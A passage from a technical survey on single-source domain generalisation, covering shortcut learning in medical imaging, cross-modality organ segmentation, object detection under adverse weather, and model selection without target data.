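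COVID-19 detectors had the same problem. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined recent detectors with tools that explain a network's outputs. They found that the detectors relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and so appeared accurate but failed at new hospitals. They blame the way researchers had assembled the training data. If the COVID-19 images come from one collection and the others from a second, for example, any difference between the collections predicts the label. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that success at another hospital does not prove that a detector uses signs of disease. Two hospitals might both X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, and a detector could then succeed at both by recognising images from that type of machine.

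Careful curation can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 datasets with networks designed to detect particular shortcuts. Positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset from computer scientists, but not in the other three, which medical professionals had curated. But a hospital's data can change over time. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a COVID-19 classifier on images that one institution had collected up to February 2021. Its AUC was 0.76 on held-out patients from that set and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which ran until January 2022.

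### Segmenting organs across scanners

Most single-source methods for medicine address segmentation, which means labelling every pixel, or every voxel of a 3D scan, with the organ it belongs to. The usual measure is the Dice score. If $A$ is the set of voxels that the model assigns to an organ and $B$ the set in the expert's annotation, the score is

$$\frac{2|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|},$$

which is 100% for a perfect match. A common test is to train on computed tomography (CT), which uses X-rays, and to segment magnetic resonance (MR) scans of the same organs, or the reverse.

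Ouyang and colleagues' causality-inspired method, CSDG, passes each source scan through several layers of random convolutions to simulate an intervention on its appearance. In *Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization*, Thaler, Urschler and colleagues (2025) point out that applying the same filters to the whole scan cannot make two similar-looking regions look different. In their MR example, the heart's left and right ventricles have similar brightness, while the muscle around them has a different brightness. In CT, the right ventricle resembles the muscle and the left ventricle stands out, so no single filter turns the MR pattern into the CT pattern.

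Their remedy uses the source annotations. Each labelled region $c$ gets its own random network $g$, with weights $\theta_c$, and the method combines the results:

$$\hat x=\sum_c m_c\odot g(x,\theta_c).$$

Here $m_c$ is a mask that is close to 1 inside region $c$ and fades out across its border. Sharp masks leave artificial edges around each organ, which the model can learn to follow. In one test that left out source matching, the method's other component, the Dice score was 65.3% with sharp masks and 88.1% with blurred ones.

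Source matching adjusts each target scan before the model segments it. If a voxel is brighter than 80% of the voxels in its scan, it receives the brightness at the 80th percentile of an average source scan:

$$v'=C_S^{-1}\big(C_T(v)\big),$$

where $C_T$ gives the share of voxels in the target scan with brightness $v$ or less, and $C_S^{-1}$ converts that share into a source brightness. This step uses target images, though only the one being segmented, and it needs no target labels and changes no weights. It is therefore closer to instance normalisation than to domain adaptation. It could go wrong if the target scan shows a different part of the body, because the shares would then mean something else.

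The ablation gives Dice scores for the abdomen (liver, spleen and kidneys) and the heart:

| Training and testing | Abdomen, CT to MR | Abdomen, MR to CT | Heart, CT to MR | Heart, MR to CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentation | 8.3% | 5.6% | 34.5% | 36.6% |
| One random network per scan | 85.4% | 85.0% | 82.9% | 84.4% |
| One random network per region | 88.1% | 83.3% | 84.2% | 86.9% |
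| One per scan, with source matching | 85.1% | 87.7% | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| One per region, with source matching | 89.5% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 88.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from applying random convolutions to the whole scan, and the two new components together add between 2.6 and 4.3 points. Thaler and colleagues' lead over earlier methods is also partly due to the rest of their system. On heart scans, CSDG scored 77.3% when trained on CT and tested on MR, while their own version with one random network per scan, which they describe as similar to CSDG, already scored 82.9%.

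The method also works between hospitals. Thaler and colleagues used prostate MR scans from six centres, with 12 to 30 scans each, training on one centre and testing on the other five. The Dice score averaged 88.2%, compared with 79.0% for the best earlier method and 70.1% for CSDG. The average gap between their method and models trained on the target domain was only 2.8 points over 16 targets and settings, although some of the test sets contained just two scans.

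Changes in shape are harder to generalise across. Models trained on CT scans of the whole heart and tested on cine MR, which records the beating heart in thick slices, scored 77.0% for the relaxed heart and 74.0% for the contracted one. Models trained on cine MR scored about 90% on both.

*Decoupling Wavelet Sub-bands for Single Source Domain Generalization in Fundus Image Segmentation* (Dey, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) alters the network instead of the images. It uses wavelets to split the network's features into coarse structure, horizontal and vertical edges, and diagonal detail. The network normalises the coarse structure, keeps edges that line up with anatomy and discards the diagonal detail as mostly noise. Trained on one dataset of retinal photographs, it beat seven earlier methods overall on five other datasets, some from handheld cameras. However, the training dataset already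 contained images from two makes of camera, so it was not strictly a single source.

### Detecting objects at night, in rain and in fog

An object detector draws a box around each object and names its class. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. For each class, average precision summarises how many of the boxes are correct and how many of the objects the detector finds. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these scores over all classes.

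In the standard driving benchmark, the detector trains on clear daytime scenes with seven classes of object, such as cars, trucks and pedestrians. It is tested on clear nights, rain at dusk, rain at night and daytime fog. *Towards General Urban Monitoring with Vision-Language Models* (Torneiro, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) traces the images to BDD100K, a large set of driving videos, and to Foggy Cityscapes, whose fog is computer-generated.

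Wu and Deng introduced the benchmark in 2022, along with a method that tries to separate domain-invariant features from the rest. Their detector reached 56.1% mAP on the source, 36.6% on clear nights and 28.2% in rain at dusk. It averaged 28.7% over the four targets, only 1 to 2.5 points above an unmodified detector, depending on which paper the baseline comes from.

The largest improvement since then came from pretraining. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the usual ResNet-101 backbone with DINOv2, a large model pretrained on unlabelled images, and kept its weights frozen. With the same Faster R-CNN detector, this raised the target average from 27.9% to 52.1%. Adding the paper's causal visual prompts raised it to 54.0%.

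The prompts are learned vectors that adjust the frozen features in every layer. Li and colleagues wanted them to suppress cues such as colour, and used cropped pictures of trucks and buses to show the danger of relying on such cues. When they raised the share of white trucks in training from 75% to 90%, accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2% on test images with the same bias and fell by 21% on unbiased ones.

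They argue that their prompts act as a back-door adjustment, a statistical correction for confounders. The argument assumes that causal features produce the strongest components of the network's attention and spurious features the weakest. If white paint were the strongest signal for a truck, the method would preserve it. An added branch offers more direct protection by filtering out low frequencies, which carry much of an image's colour. However, removing the filter lowered the score by only 0.9 points.

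Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Anchored Generalized Manifold Regression for Unknown-Domain Object Detection*, published in July 2026, train the network to undo simulated changes. A language model writes descriptions of new conditions, and CLIP's encoding of each description sets the style of the altered features. A second process blurs the features and partly restores them. If $z$ is an object's original feature vector, $z'$ the altered one and $p_k$ a learned prototype for class $k$, training minimises

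$$-\log\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(h(z'),\,p_y)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(h(z'),\,p_k)/\tau}}+\tfrac12\,\|h(z')-h(z)\|^2 ,$$

where $h$ is a small network, sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. The first term pulls the altered object towards the prototype of its class $y$, and the second pulls it towards its unaltered version. Zhang and colleagues describe this as returning features to a manifold, the region where normal examples of a class lie. The detector does not apply $h$ at test time, however, so the benefit must come from what training has done to the rest of the network. One of their example descriptions is of driving on a rainy night, which is also one of the four targets.

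*GIFT* (2026), from October 2026, starts from the idea that fine-tuning damages useful relations between pretrained features. It multiplies frozen weight matrices by a product of six reflections, each of the form

$$H=I-2vv^\top,\qquad \|v\|=1,$$

where training chooses the vector $v$. A reflection preserves lengths and angles. The full method then relaxes this by mixing the reflected weights with the originals and rescaling individual channels.

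The table gives mAP for each condition. The ResNet-101 rows use Faster R-CNN and the DINOv2 rows use a newer detector, so only rows with the same backbone are comparable.

| Backbone | Method | Clear day (source) | Clear night | Rain at dusk | Rain at night | Fog | Target average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Wu and Deng | 56.1% | 36.6% | 28.2% | 16.6% | 33.5% | 28.7% |
| ResNet-101 | Manifold regression | 56.2% | 47.4% | 42.2% | 28.1% | 42.8% | 40.1% |
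| DINOv2 | Frozen backbone only | 71.2% | 59.5% | 60.8% | 42.6% | 53.5% | 54.1% |
| DINOv2 | Causal visual prompts | 73.7% | 61.2% | 64.6% | 47.6% | 56.5% | 57.5% |
| DINOv2 | Manifold regression | 71.2% | 62.4% | 63.7% | 46.9% | 58.2% | 57.8% |
| DINOv2 | GIFT | 76.0% | 63.3% | 65.9% | 49.9% | 58.3% | 59.4% |

With ResNet-101, manifold regression scored more than 11 points higher than the 2022 method. With DINOv2, the three recent methods score within two points of each other, and the best scores 5.3 points higher than a frozen backbone.

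Preserving geometry probably explains only part of GIFT's result. Channel scaling without the reflections raised the average from 54.1% to 56.9%. LoRA, a common way to fine-tune large models, changed the angles between features less than the causal prompts did, but scored lower (54.9% against 57.5%). GIFT beat the causal prompts by 7.9 points on street scenes with artificial noise, blur and weather, and by 8.1 points on the clean versions. This suggests that GIFT is a better detector overall, not that it is less sensitive to corruption.

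### Shifts that can and cannot be simulated

Augmentation works well for physical changes that a designer can describe, such as darkness, blur or the contrast between tissues. But it leaves the labels unchanged, including any effects of the annotators' habits, and it modifies images of patients or streets already in the source.

The two largest gaps between Thaler and colleagues' method and models trained on the target illustrate this. The first was 9.5 points, for abdominal organs, with one MR dataset as the source and a large CT dataset as the target. The MR dataset's annotators had counted the renal pelvis, the cavity where urine collects, as part of the kidney, but the other datasets' annotators had not. A model trained on the MR dataset therefore marked the renal pelvis as kidney on CT scans. With a different MR dataset as the source, the gap was 2.7 points. No filter applied to the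 source scans could have given the model the target's labelling convention.

The second gap, 12.0 points, was at a prostate centre where unusually many patients had cancer. The centre's equipment also differed, and its test set had only two scans, so the cause is less certain. But Thaler and colleagues saw a similar pattern in individual failures, which mostly involved organs that disease seemed to have altered, such as an enlarged spleen. Their model segmented that spleen properly when they trained it on a larger CT dataset.

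Patient mix also affects how likely a patient with a genuine sign of disease is to have the disease. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients at every hospital. At Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2%, about 82% of the flagged patients have pneumonia. At the NIH's rate of 1.2%, only about 10% do. A hospital can imitate a different disease rate by resampling its own patients, but it must know a new hospital's rate to correct the predictions there.

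| What differs in the target | What a designer can do with source data alone |
|---|---|
| Scanner contrast or brightness | Apply random filters, to the whole scan or to each region |
| Darkness, rain or fog | Edit images, or alter features using text descriptions |
| How common a disease is | Resample patients, if the target's rate is known |
| Organ shapes altered by disease | Warp the images, which covers only some of these changes |
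| What annotators count as part of an organ | Nothing, without the target's labelling rules |
| A mark or machine linked to the diagnosis | Remove or randomise it, if someone has noticed it |

The last row also applies to driving. Li and colleagues could easily have recoloured the trucks once they had noticed that many in the source were white. The driving benchmark mostly tests changes of light and weather, which designers can name in advance, so a high score on it gives little evidence of how a model handles cues that nobody has noticed.

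## Choosing and comparing models without target data

Researchers must choose between single-domain generalisation (SDG) methods and choose each method's settings, such as the learning rate or the strength of an augmentation. In ordinary machine learning, researchers hold back some of the training data, measure each candidate's accuracy on it and keep the best. In SDG the held-back data come from the source domain, so they contain the same spurious features as the training data.

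### When source accuracy misleads

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe choosing settings as a learning problem "at least as hard as fitting the model". Like training, it requires an assumption about how the target relates to the source, and source validation assumes that the two are similar. In the earlier example, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in the source and colour 85%, so source validation selects the model that follows colour. If both features predicted the label perfectly, the model that follows shape and the model that follows colour would score the same.

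Source and target accuracy can also be inversely related on real data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) used Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from five hospitals labelled for tumours. They pretrained ten networks with different random seeds, then retrained the last layer of each many times, for one to ten passes through the data. Among versions of the same network, those with higher source accuracy tended to have lower target accuracy. The pattern disappeared when they pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions trained for ten passes, which may explain why earlier studies missed it. They found inverse patterns of varying strength on four of five other datasets.

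Source accuracy is a better guide on some benchmarks. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on several source domains at once, using 64 combinations of ordinary settings such as learning rate and dropout. The rank correlation between source validation accuracy and target accuracy averaged 0.81 on VLCS and 0.94 on Office-Home. Many of the worst combinations probably produced models that did poorly on any images, so source images were enough to identify them.

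Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that source and target accuracy can agree because many popular benchmarks contain no shift that makes spurious features harmful. Under a shift that did reveal reliance on these features, the two accuracies should not have a strong positive correlation. A benchmark on which source validation works well may therefore be a poor test of whether a model avoids spurious features. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that a positive correlation over a whole test set can also hide groups of images for which it does not hold.

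### Oracle validation and the DomainBed results

Oracle validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on the target domain. It breaks the rules of SDG, and a user who had labelled target images could simply train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept it as a valid way to compare methods, but they used it to find out how much the selection rule matters. They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine algorithms on seven multi-source datasets. These are some of the results, averaged over test domains:

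| Algorithm | Coloured digits, source validation | Coloured digits, oracle | All seven datasets, source validation | All seven datasets, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0% | 58.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 70.2% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| CORAL | 51.7% | 57.6% | 67.2% | 69.1% |

With source validation, IRM is no better than ERM on the coloured digits, but with oracle validation it is almost 12 points better. Researchers who tuned their own method on the target and the baseline on the source could report a large gain that came mostly from the difference in tuning.

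Under each selection rule, no algorithm beat ERM's overall average by more than about a point. On four standard benchmarks, ERM also beat the best results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found in earlier papers. They credit a larger backbone, careful tuning, strong augmentation (including random crops and colour changes) and, on one benchmark, more training data. They trained on several domains, so their finding does not contradict the much larger gains over ERM in SDG papers, but it does mean that those gains are only as credible as the ERM baseline they are measured against. In the single-source experiments described earlier, changing only the optimiser changed the average by more than PseudoDomainBed's best combination gained over ERM.

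With several source domains, a researcher can also hold out one for validation, train on the others and repeat this for each source. This is impossible with one source because no data would remain for training. Even with several sources, the method has not helped much. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, ERM averaged 63.8% accuracy when models were selected this way, compared with 67.0% under ordinary source validation.

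Zaveri combined the two approaches in a rule that shortlists the 16 settings with the best ordinary validation scores, then picks the one with the highest and most even accuracy on held-out source domains. Zaveri developed the rule on two datasets and fixed it before testing on two others with 14 target domains. It gained 0.1 points over ordinary source validation (95% interval −0.7 to 1.0) and lowered accuracy on nine of the 14 targets. All 14 choices had improved the score on the held-out sources, so better results on a simulated new domain did not reliably carry over to a real one.

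### Validating on altered source images

In *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization*, Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2024) build a validation set from the source alone by editing the held-out images. They use 76 edits in ten groups: arithmetic, artistic, blur, colour, contrast, convolution, edges, geometry, segmentation and weather. Each held-out image appears ten times, once with a random edit from each group. They create this set once and use it to compare all the candidate models.

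If a network has already trained on the same edits, its validation score will be too high. For methods that use the edits in training, Efthymiadis and colleagues therefore split the groups in half:

1. Train on images altered with half of the groups, and validate on images altered with the other half.
2. Swap the halves and repeat.
3. Choose the settings with the best average validation accuracy.
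4. Train the final network with those settings and all ten groups.

The researchers first compared published methods, ordinary training and their own method on PACS and on Mini-DomainNet, a 126-class subset of DomainNet. Source validation had a weak negative correlation with test accuracy and ranked most of the specialised methods below ordinary training. Augmented validation had a strong positive correlation, and the model it picked scored higher than the one source validation picked, by 22.2 points on the PACS targets and 7.3 points on Mini-DomainNet. Augmented validation overestimated ACVC, probably because ACVC's training includes some of the validation edits and the researchers had not applied the two-way split to it.

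In a larger experiment, the researchers trained more than 4,500 networks and used each validation rule to choose a learning rate and one of their own variants. NICO++ contains photographs of objects in different settings, such as on grass or in dim light. The table gives the test accuracy of each chosen model.

| Benchmark | Backbone | Source validation | Augmented validation | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
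| Digits | LeNet | 72.5% | 82.6% | 83.8% |
| PACS | ResNet-18 | 51.8% | 65.9% | 66.2% |
| PACS | Small vision transformer | 68.7% | 74.5% | 75.7% |
| Mini-DomainNet | AlexNet | 39.8% | 48.9% | 49.1% |
| Mini-DomainNet | ResNet-18 | 53.0% | 57.4% | 57.9% |
| NICO++ | ResNet-18 | 26.9% | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Camelyon17 | ResNet-50 | 78.7% | 93.6% | 94.5% |

Models chosen by augmented validation reached more than 98% of the oracle's accuracy on average and were 15.4% better, in relative terms, than those chosen by source validation. With the vision transformer on PACS, seven variants tied for the highest source accuracy, so the source validation figure for that case is their average. A version of augmented validation with one edit per image also predicted test accuracy much better than source validation did, so the larger size of the augmented set does not explain its advantage.

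The benefit of augmented validation depends on what the user is choosing. Over several variants and benchmarks, it gained an average of 0.7 points when used to choose the learning rate, but 3.4 points when used to choose how much weight training should give to shape. In one PACS experiment, the shape weight selected by source validation led to 35.8% test accuracy, while the one selected by augmented validation led to 57.1%. A bad learning rate usually lowers source accuracy too. The shape weight changes which features the network uses, and a bad choice may not lower accuracy on source images.

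### Training on edge maps

The shape weight is part of a training method that Efthymiadis and colleagues propose in the same paper. The method turns each image into a black-and-white map of thin edges by blurring the image, finding sharp changes in brightness, thinning the resulting lines, applying a threshold and deleting small fragments. During training, it varies the blur and the threshold at random, so the maps differ in detail.

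One network learns from both the image and its edge map, with the loss $\ell_I+\lambda\ell_S$, where $\ell_I$ is the loss on the image, $\ell_S$ the loss on the edge map and $\lambda$ the shape weight. At test time, the method can combine the two predictions for each class as

$$p_I^{\,w}\,p_S^{\,1-w},$$

where $p_I$ is the probability from the image and $p_S$ the probability from the edge map. The main version uses $w=0.75$. The ablation below uses AlexNet, with the photographs of PACS as the source:

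| Training | Testing | Average | Art | Cartoon | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Images | 43.5% | 54.3% | 37.3% | 38.8% |
| Images and unthinned edges | Images | 51.8% | 58.4% | 41.2% | 55.7% |
| Images and edge maps | Images | 57.9% | 58.5% | 48.2% | 67.0% |
| Images and edge maps | Both | 59.0% | 59.1% | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Edited images | Images | 58.2% | 63.1% | 48.5% | 62.9% |
| Edited images and edge maps | Images | 60.5% | 63.2% | 50.6% | 67.7% |
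| Edited images and edge maps | Both | 61.0% | 63.6% | 50.8% | 68.5% |

Edge maps alone raise the average by 14.4 points and the edits alone by 14.7, but together they raise it by only 17.0, so they seem to solve much of the same problem. Using edge maps at test time adds little. Separate networks for images and edge maps reached only 53.3%, compared with 59.0% for one network that handled both. This suggests that edge maps help more by changing what the shared network learns from photographs than by providing a second prediction.

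Sketches gained the most, nearly 30 points, but an edge map is already close to a sketch. NICO++ is a harder test because all its domains are photographs. There, edge maps added 2.2 points to a baseline of 23.8%, and the edits added another 1.3.

### Spurious features that the edits do not change

Augmented validation cannot detect reliance on a spurious feature that none of the 76 edits alters. For example, suppose that chest X-rays contain a metal token that reveals the hospital, and that a classifier using the token is right on 95% of the source images while one using the lungs is right on 85%. If the edits leave the token legible but blur some signs of disease, the lung classifier might fall to 80% on the altered images. The token classifier would then lead by 15 points in augmented validation, compared with 10 in source validation.

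Changing the feature in one group of edits may not be enough either. In the example with 75% and 85% agreement, suppose that one group in ten randomises the colour and the other nine leave both features alone. A model that follows colour scores

$$0.9\times85\%+0.1\times50\%=81.5\%$$

on the altered images, still well above the 75% for shape. Three of the ten groups would have to randomise colour before the shape model won. If shape and colour both predicted the source label perfectly, one group would break the tie, because the colour model would drop to 95% and the shape model would stay at 100%.

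Comparing scores across the ten groups can show which of the features changed by the edits a model depends on. A model that scores 85% on nine groups and 50% on the colour group depends on colour. Whether colour is spurious can't be determined from these scores, so the user still needs to know that.

The near-oracle results come from benchmarks that suit the selection rule. The domains in Digits, PACS and Mini-DomainNet differ mainly in appearance, and the rule's edits also change mainly appearance. The artistic and edge groups of edits probably produce images similar to the drawings in PACS. Success on these benchmarks therefore does not show that the rule would detect a model's reliance on a hospital token.

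### Pretrained backbones and the choice of source

Most PACS experiments start from a backbone pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Efthymiadis and colleagues therefore accept only photographs as a strict single source for PACS. A network pretrained on photographs and then trained on sketches has learned from two domains, and photographs are no longer an unseen target. (With CLIP, whose web data include drawings, even photographs are not a strict choice.)

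The score depends heavily on the source domain. In results that Efthymiadis and colleagues collected for a ResNet-18, ERM averaged 68.8% on the other domains when trained on art, 70.0% when trained on cartoons, 39.4% on sketches and 38.9% on photographs. The average over the four sources is 54.3%, more than 15 points above the score for training on photographs. *PAPT++* reports the four-source average, while *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* reports results for training on photographs. Learning to Diversify scores 65.2% when averaged over the four sources and 52.3% when trained on photographs.

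*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much pretraining contributes in multi-source tests by comparing full fine-tuning of a ResNet-50 with training only its last layer, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged. On Office-Home, accuracy was 67.9% with the last layer alone and 65.5% with full fine-tuning. On PACS, the two were about level when photographs were the target (97.7% and 97.4%), but the last layer alone was far worse on sketches (45.9% against 77.1%). The pretrained features did best on targets that resembled ImageNet. With MoCo-v2 pretraining, which uses no class labels, accuracy on Office-Home fell to 43.4% with the last layer alone and 57.3% with full fine-tuning.

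Yu and colleagues recommend two changes:

- Compare methods using backbones pretrained without labels, or train from scratch if the dataset is large enough.
- Test each trained model on several target domains, because settings tuned to one target are less likely to suit them all. On three NICO++ domains, the advantage of oracle over source validation fell from 1.3 points with one target to 0.7 with three.

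SDG researchers usually test on several targets already, so they benefit from the second change if they use the same settings for every target. The first change affects the rankings more. When Yu and colleagues retested ten algorithms with a MoCo-v2 backbone, RSC, which switches off the most influential features during training, rose from seventh to second, and Fishr fell from third to eighth. SWAD, which searches for flat minima, stayed first. The ranking of algorithms trained from scratch had a correlation of 0.26 with the ranking under supervised pretraining, and about 0.6 with the rankings under two kinds of label-free pretraining. Some of the movement may be noise, since Fishr in eighth place was only 0.3 points behind ERM in sixth.

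Label-free pretraining still exposes the network to many images, so it reduces the leakage but doesn't eliminate it. Yu and colleagues' protocol is meant to measure what a training method adds, and they also accept that someone who only wants high accuracy should use the strongest backbone available.

### Reading the published scores

A newer backbone does not always raise the score. With photographs as the source, published ERM results on PACS are 46.4% for AlexNet and 38.9% for the newer ResNet-18. Cho and Chunara used AlexNet for PACS and a three-layer fully connected network for Digits, so their results should not be ranked with PACS results from ResNet-18 or Digits results from LeNet, a small convolutional network.

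Baselines vary even when the backbone and the sources match. For a ResNet-18 averaged over all four PACS sources, ERM scores 54.3% in results collected by Efthymiadis and colleagues and 60.7% in *Humanoid-inspired Causal Representation Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025). The comparison of progressive random convolutions gave 63.2%, and training on the source alone gave 46.6% in PAPT's ablation. This range of almost 17 points is larger than most gains papers claim. Copying results also introduces mistakes. Efthymiadis and colleagues list meta-causal learning trained on photographs at 59.6% in one table and 62.6% in another, apparently because the figures for photographs and sketches were swapped.

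Following earlier work, they trained on pooled data from three Camelyon17 hospitals, without using the hospital labels, and tested on the other two, so these results are not single-source. Pooling gives the network a variety of stains and scanners that one hospital would lack. The gain from augmented validation also depends on the baseline. It is about 15 points over ordinary training, the method selected by source validation, which scored 78.7% in their own run. It would be about 7 points over the published ERM score in their comparison, which is 86.4%.

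All scores within a column of the next table share the same source and backbone. Digits scores use LeNet with MNIST as the source, and PACS scores use a ResNet-18 with photographs as the source.

| Method | Year | Digits | PACS | How the researchers chose settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | | 52.0% | 38.9% | Scores copied from earlier papers |
| Random convolutions | 2020 | 74.6% | | Share of filtered images by target accuracy |
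| Progressive random convolutions | 2023 | 81.4% | 62.9% | Several settings by benchmark accuracy |
| Edge maps with edited images | 2024 | 82.6% | 65.9% | Augmented validation |
| BiSDG | 2026 | 82.7% | 65.3% | No rule stated |
| PAPT++ | 2026 | | 61.1% | Without target data |

The gain of about 30 points on Digits and 27 on PACS since ERM is real progress in handling changes of appearance. It is much larger than the spread between published ERM scores on Digits, and on PACS a similar method also gained 17 points with AlexNet. Tuning on the target does not explain the gain either, because the edge-map method's settings were chosen without target data, and oracle validation would have added only 1.2 points on Digits and 0.3 on PACS. However, researchers knew what the target domains looked like when they designed these methods, and no selection rule can correct for that.

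The differences between the top methods are too small to show which is best. BiSDG is 0.1 points ahead of edge maps on Digits and 0.6 behind on PACS, where its results on individual targets had standard deviations of 1.4 to 1.9 points across five runs. Its researchers also tested several settings on SYN, one of the Digits targets, and the values that performed best there are the same ones they used in the main experiments. They may have fixed those values before testing on SYN, but the paper does not make this clear.

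The choice of source domain can reverse the ranking of two methods. Averaged over all four PACS sources, PAPT++ scores 73.4% and the edge-map method 70.4%. When both are trained only on photographs, PAPT++ is almost 5 points behind, probably because its image generator helps most when the source is sketches.
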